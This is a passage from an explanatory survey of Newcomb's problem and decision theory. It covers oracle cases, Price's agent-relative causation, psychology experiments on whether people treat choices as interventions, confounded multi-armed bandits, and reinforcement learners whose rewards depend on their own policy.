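Stern says of the smoker who hears from an oracle that his lungs will blacken that "you should go ahead and smoke", because they will blacken no matter what. Gallow objects with a version of the case in which the man is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs. Gallow argues that this man knows his lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken no matter what he does. If he smokes and dies of cancer, his choice will have caused his death. If he finds himself abstaining, he should start to suspect that the oracle was wrong or that he misheard.

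The same problem arises in a simpler case. Someone can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she models this news as an intervention, then in her model she will be $100 richer whichever sum she takes, so Stern's rule permits her to take the $1. Gallow compares her to a man who knows that he will oversleep and miss a meeting, and who therefore concludes that he has no reason to get up. The man's knowledge depends on his own irrational behaviour, so he should not take it for granted when deciding what to do.

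In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern answers that these agents have no genuine choice. They can be certain that the news is true because of the choice they are making, so the choice is not independent of their evidence. The standards of rational choice do not apply to them, and it does not matter what they do. His Chance Indifference condition, which requires every option to have the same chance, would explain why. In the invented birthweight example, the oracle's news raises the chance that the woman will smoke from 0.5 to about 0.74.

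A problem with this reply is that it implies the person offered $1 or $100 makes no mistake by taking the $1, even though she understands both options and can take either. The reply also requires certainty, and Gallow's smoker is only very confident. If he thinks there is a 1% probability that something else will blacken his lungs, Stern's approach seems to require him to base his choice on that case alone, and so to smoke.

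### Causation from the agent's standpoint

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses foreknowledge to challenge the idea of causation that CDT relies on. In a game he calls Chewcomb, God offers a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and losing costs nothing. Satan, who can see the future, adds that when the player bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time.

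| | Value using the coin's chances | Value using Satan's information |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

Lewis held that reliable news about how a coin will land should override its known chance, and here the news favours betting on tails. If the player may also decline to bet, Satan's figure becomes a probability conditional on betting, but Lewis's CDT weights the two results by their unconditional probabilities. Price argues that the only unconditional figure available is 0.5, so CDT would recommend heads. It would be odd if the option of turning down a free bet changed which bet was better.

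A causal theorist can resist this step by allowing the player to predict her own choice. Since the bet is free, the player can be nearly certain that she will take it, which makes her unconditional probability of tails close to 0.99. Under CDT, tails is the better bet once she is more than about 34% confident that she will bet. Price would not accept this, because he agrees with Levi that an agent cannot predict her own choice while deliberating about it.

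Price models his own solution on Ned Hall's proposal about chance. Hall thinks that if a crystal ball gives good reason to expect tails, we should say that the chance of tails is high, not that the evidence overrides the chance. Similarly, Price thinks that to believe an act causes an outcome is to hold that someone deliberating about the act should treat it as making the outcome more probable. If one-boxing makes the million more probable from the chooser's standpoint, it also counts as causing the million, and CDT recommends one-boxing. Someone who prefers the ordinary notion of causation can keep it, but must then accept that causal beliefs are a poor guide to action in such strange cases. Price recommends one-boxing under either notion, though he sides with two-boxers in more realistic problems, such as the medical ones.

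Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. But it implies, as Gallow notes, that putting the sticker on your own gift causes Santa to have put the toy there, and many critics will reject that. His account also separates causation from experiment. When a radioactive device selects the act, an ordinary predictor's forecast does not change with the act, so most users of causal graphs would deny that the act causes the forecast. Price can answer that his account concerns an agent who is deliberating, not one whose act a device selects.

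### What carries over to Newcomb's problem

Gallow uses the sticker to make a further argument against Glymour and Meek's claim that followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree only about the nature of choice. Two people can agree that placing the sticker is an intervention and still disagree about whether its position matters, because one follows EDT and the other CDT.

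A version of Newcomb's problem with an oracle has the same structure. Suppose the chooser is certain that she is intervening and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. An oracle then tells her that the prediction will be right. Whether the prediction is right depends on both the prediction and her choice, so it is a collider. Given this news, the box is certain to be full if she intervenes to take one box and certain to be empty if she intervenes to take both. EDT's rule now favours one-boxing by $1,000,000 to $1,000, even though only the oracle's news links her choice to the prediction.

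In the ordinary problem, nobody has told her the prediction or whether it will prove correct. She has only the predictor's past record, which is not exotic evidence. The exotic cases therefore do not undermine Glymour and Meek's claim that an intervention would be independent of what is in the box, but they also give her no reason to think her choice is an intervention.

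## What experiments with people and learning algorithms show

Stern suggested that people assume by default that their decisions are interventions, but he cited no experiments. Psychologists have tested a very similar claim, and computer scientists have studied learning programs that make the same assumption while hidden causes influence the programs' actions. This evidence can show whether people treat their choices as interventions and what a learner loses by doing so. It doesn't settle which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem, because people may reason badly about their own choices, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether an agent's winnings show that she chose well.

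### Choosing by causes

In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), Sloman and Hagmayer proposed that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. Someone who reasons this way will not treat her own choice as evidence of whatever normally causes such choices.

An invented example shows how one could test whether people treat their own choices as interventions. Suppose all participants learn that 70% of people who keep a diary sleep well, compared with 40% of everyone else. One group also hears that writing helps people sleep by calming the mind, while the other hears that orderly people tend both to keep diaries and to sleep well, and that writing itself has no effect on sleep. If participants condition on the act, both groups have the same reason to start a diary. If they treat it as an intervention, only the first group has a reason.

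Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (2009) reports four experiments. In two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario, not on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. The results also suggested that people use causal models to predict the results of an act.

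These results support Stern's suggestion about the default, but they do not show that anyone believes her choice has no causes. A participant could compare the options by supposing that she takes each one, as a causal decision theorist does, while accepting that her character will determine what she picks. Sloman and Hagmayer's description of interventions as "imaginary" fits this reading.

An evidential decision theorist could also explain such results. A participant who considers keeping a diary because an experimenter has just asked her about it has little reason to attribute her choice to orderliness. Her choice is then only weak evidence that she is orderly, so EDT gives her little reason to start a diary either. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a scenario in which the correlation clearly extends to the participant's own choice, as it does in Newcomb's problem.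 Most of the magazine readers who wrote in about it favoured one-boxing. They were not a random sample, but their letters suggest that many people abandon the default when a predictor's success makes the correlation hard to ignore.

In *Causal reasoning in decision making*, Saito and Shimazaki take Hagmayer and Sloman's theory to imply also that people reason only from the arrows in a causal diagram and ignore how common a cause is or how strongly it acts. Ignoring these facts would be a shortcut that doesn't follow from treating a choice as an intervention, because people who treat it that way still need them to work out how much an act is worth.

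### Cold water and good signs

An older experiment seems to point the other way. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about athletics, and the researchers misled them into believing that how long they could stand the cold revealed their health. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed was a sign of good health.

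Changing how long a person endures cold water does not make them healthier. If the students had treated the time as something they were setting, they would have had no reason to change it, because a time produced on purpose is not evidence about a person's health. The students seem to have changed a sign of their health in the hope of being healthier.

The conflict with Hagmayer and Sloman's results is smaller than it looks. A participant who picks an option in a written scenario knows that she has picked it, but a student with her arm in cold water cannot easily tell whether she took it out because she had reached her limit or because she had decided to. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argued that self-deception depends on this kind of uncertainty, which lets people intervene but choose to view the act as an observation. They tested the idea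 in four experiments in which participants tracked a dot.

*Effort denial in self-deception* offers a similar model, in which people divide their belief between two causes of an act: free choice and something outside conscious control. Some invented figures show how the model works. Suppose 50% of people are in good health, but 80% of those who naturally tolerate the cold for a long time are. Let w be a student's probability that her own long immersion was natural, and suppose that making an effort has no connection with health. Then:

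Pr(good health) = w × 0.8 + (1 − w) × 0.5

If she admits that she was probably trying, with w = 0.2, her probability of good health is 0.56. If she persuades herself that she was hardly trying, with w = 0.9, it is 0.77. The formula has the same form as the average Stern considered for a chooser who is unsure whether she is intervening, but the student adjusts the weights to reach the conclusion she wants.

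In an experiment reported with the model, women changed their tolerance of pain when doing so would be good news about their future skin quality, but their own judgments of effort implied that they had not tried to. If they had thought a deliberate change was equally good news, they would not have needed to deny the effort. The denial suggests that people who act to produce good signs still understand, at some level, that an intervention is not a sign of its usual causes.

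Psychologists disagree about what happens in such cases. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) contrasts the view that part of the self actively manipulates information with a "deflationary" view that self-deception is only judgement biased by motives. On the deflationary view, the students need not have had any hidden plan to improve their results.

Neither view implies that one-boxers deceive themselves. The students' sign stops being good evidence once they admit they were trying to produce it. But the chooser in Newcomb's problem can admit she is taking one box to get the million, and her choice is still good evidence that the box is full, because the predictor is also right about people who choose for that reason.

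### A gambler's inclination

In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. It must try each machine often enough to learn its rate without wasting too many turns on bad ones. Standard methods look for the machine that pays best on average when selected, which amounts to comparing the average payouts under do(A=a) for each machine a. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) showed that this can fail when hidden factors influence both the choice and the payout.

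In their example, a casino discovers that two factors predict which of two machines a gambler will be drawn to: whether she is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. She does not know that they influence her. The casino installs machines that detect both factors and adjust the chance of winning. The four combinations are equally common:

| | Machine she is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
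|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

A law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit players and assign each one a machine at random:

Pr(win | do(machine 1)) = (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.3

Pr(win | do(machine 2)) = (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.3

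The casino passes, but ordinary gamblers play the machine they are drawn to, and they win only 15% of the time on either one, because (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. Neither set of figures is a reason to prefer one machine to the other. Bareinboim and his co-authors ran several standard learning methods on the problem, and none did better than choosing a machine by coin toss.

A gambler can do better by using her inclination as evidence about the hidden factors. If she feels drawn to machine 1, she is either sober with no blinking lights or drunk with blinking lights. Machine 1 then pays 15% of the time, and machine 2 pays (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 45%. If she feels drawn to machine 2, the figures are reversed. She should always play the other machine, which wins three times as often as following her inclination and half as often again as choosing at random. With N for her inclination, the rule is:

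Choose the a that maximises Pr(win | do(A=a), N=n)

The 45% can also be worked out without seeing the hidden factors. Half of the players whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have chosen it anyway, and players who choose it win 15% of the time. If x is the winning rate of the other half, then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x = 0.3, so x = 0.45. This calculation needs both the randomised trial and the record of what gamblers do when left alone.

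In another version, machine 1 looks better when gamblers choose freely (they win 40% of the time on it and 15% on machine 2), but machine 2 looks better when players are assigned at random (they win 37.5% of the time on it and 35% on machine 1). By the same arithmetic, a gambler drawn to machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and one drawn to machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1. The best policy is again to play the machine the gambler is not drawn to.

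Bareinboim and colleagues simulated both versions, averaging the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 turns each. They measured regret, which is how much less a learner can expect to win than a player who can see the hidden factors. All three learners used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from the learner's current beliefs and plays the machine with the higher rate.

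| What the learner uses | Regret in the first casino | Regret in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Results of its own plays | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Those results and its inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Those results, its inclination and records of free play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The figure of 150.5 is close to what the payout table implies, since a learner that wins 30% of the time instead of 45% averages 0.15 fewer wins per turn, or 150 fewer over 1,000 turns.

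The successful learners still treat the final choice as an intervention. The standard learner goes wrong by ignoring its own inclination, so it averages over hidden conditions that it could partly tell apart. An evidential decision theorist who knew her inclination would reach the same conclusion about what to do by ordinary conditioning, because the hidden factors influence her act only through the inclination. The casino example is therefore no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

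The same rule recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor detects only an inclination that the chooser can notice, which is the case in which the tickle defence works. The casino's machines are like that predictor because they detect drunkenness and blinking lights and do not adjust the payout again if the gambler changes her mind. If a machine could predict her final choice, the strategy of going against her inclination would fail.

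### Regret whichever way one chooses

Pearl had earlier used the same arithmetic in a puzzle about free will. In an imaginary study, researchers randomly assign 200 students to two schools, 100 to each, and half the students at each school pass a state exam. Another 200 students choose their own school, 100 choosing each, and all of them fail. Joe has just chosen school A, and the puzzle is what would have happened if he had gone to school B.

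Half of the students assigned to B would have chosen it anyway, and students who choose B always fail. The half who passed must therefore be the ones who would have chosen A. So if Joe is typical of the students who choose A, he is certain to fail at A and would certainly have passed at B.

Suppose Joe reads the study before he enrols. He decides to switch to B, but then notices that he is now one of the students who choose B, all of whom failed. So he switches back to A, but the same reasoning applies there. He seems bound to regret either choice, and a coin toss seems to offer him better odds than his own judgement.

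Pearl answers that the data describe students who chose without reasoning in this way. Joe should switch once, because his first inclination puts him among the students who were about to choose A. If he then reflects on how hopeless both choices look, he may no longer resemble anyone in the study, and the data would not show how he would do. If he dismisses the figures because he thinks he is special, and the students in the study thought the same, the data still apply to him and he will fail.

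Whether it matters that a student changes his mind depends on why students fail. Pearl suggests that school A might neglect mathematics and school B history, while the exam requires both. If students choose the school that suits their strengths, they never learn the subject they are bad at. A student who is weak at mathematics would then pass at B no matter how often he had changed his mind. The regress begins only when he treats each new intention as the uninformed preference that the study recorded.

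### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

In the casino, the payout depends on hidden facts and on the machine played. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs whose rewards also depend directly on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they select each act. They give the example of a driverless car. If it drives carefully on randomly selected days and other drivers do not know which days those are, care will appear to prevent accidents while adding little time to journeys. This trial measures the effect of a careful act, but not the effect of a policy of always driving carefully. If everybody knows the car follows that policy, other drivers may cut in front of it, making journeys slower and reducing some of the safety benefit.

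Their version of Newcomb's problem has a visible reward of 5 and an opaque box that holds 10 or nothing. If the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p, taking both is worth 10p + 5, and the policy as a whole earns an average of 5 + 5p:

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Average reward of the policy |
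|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A value-based learner estimates the reward for each act and increasingly picks the act with the higher estimate. It sometimes picks an act at random to keep learning. This random pick does not change the policy that the predictor has read, so it works like an intervention on the act. In every row of the table, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one box, so the learner shifts towards taking both. Its average reward, which can start as high as 10, then falls to 5.

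Bell and his co-authors proved a general result about such learners. If a learner eventually almost always selects the act it rates highest, and its estimates become accurate when its policy settles down, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. This means that every act the policy selects is at least as good as the alternatives, given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, although always taking one box earns twice as much. A learner that stopped experimenting too early could remain a one-boxer, but only because it had never learned that taking both boxes pays more given its current policy.

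The result shows that a program cannot discover the effects of its policy by comparing acts while the policy stays the same. It does not refute CDT, which also favours one-boxing for an agent who can choose her policy before the prediction.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary learning environment can represent these versions because the reward depends only on the act. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxing earns far more on average than two-boxing, so the same kind of learner would take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learning programs learned the act with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's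 problem. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without being able to foresee each random choice.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A program that always gives most of the probability to the act it currently rates highest cannot follow that policy, so the city it rates highest keeps changing. Programs whose probability of choosing an act rises smoothly with the act's estimated value can settle in some problems. In a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the two cities are equally good when the program goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, these programs reliably reached that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and his co-authors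 also constructed a problem with three acts in which such programs almost certainly never settle.

One remedy is to assign values to whole policies instead of acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper that builds on Bell and colleagues' work, tests an agent that does this. In the test, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Switching from always taking both boxes to always taking only the opaque one adds $10 × (2α − 1) to the average winnings from the opaque box, where α is the predictor's accuracy, but gives up the visible $1. One-boxing is therefore better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

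The agent did not have to learn any of this, because its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. A program without that information would have to try different policies and compare its average reward under each. Bell and his co-authors had mentioned programs that learn to predict reward from the whole policy as a possible approach, but said it was not yet clear how practical they would be.
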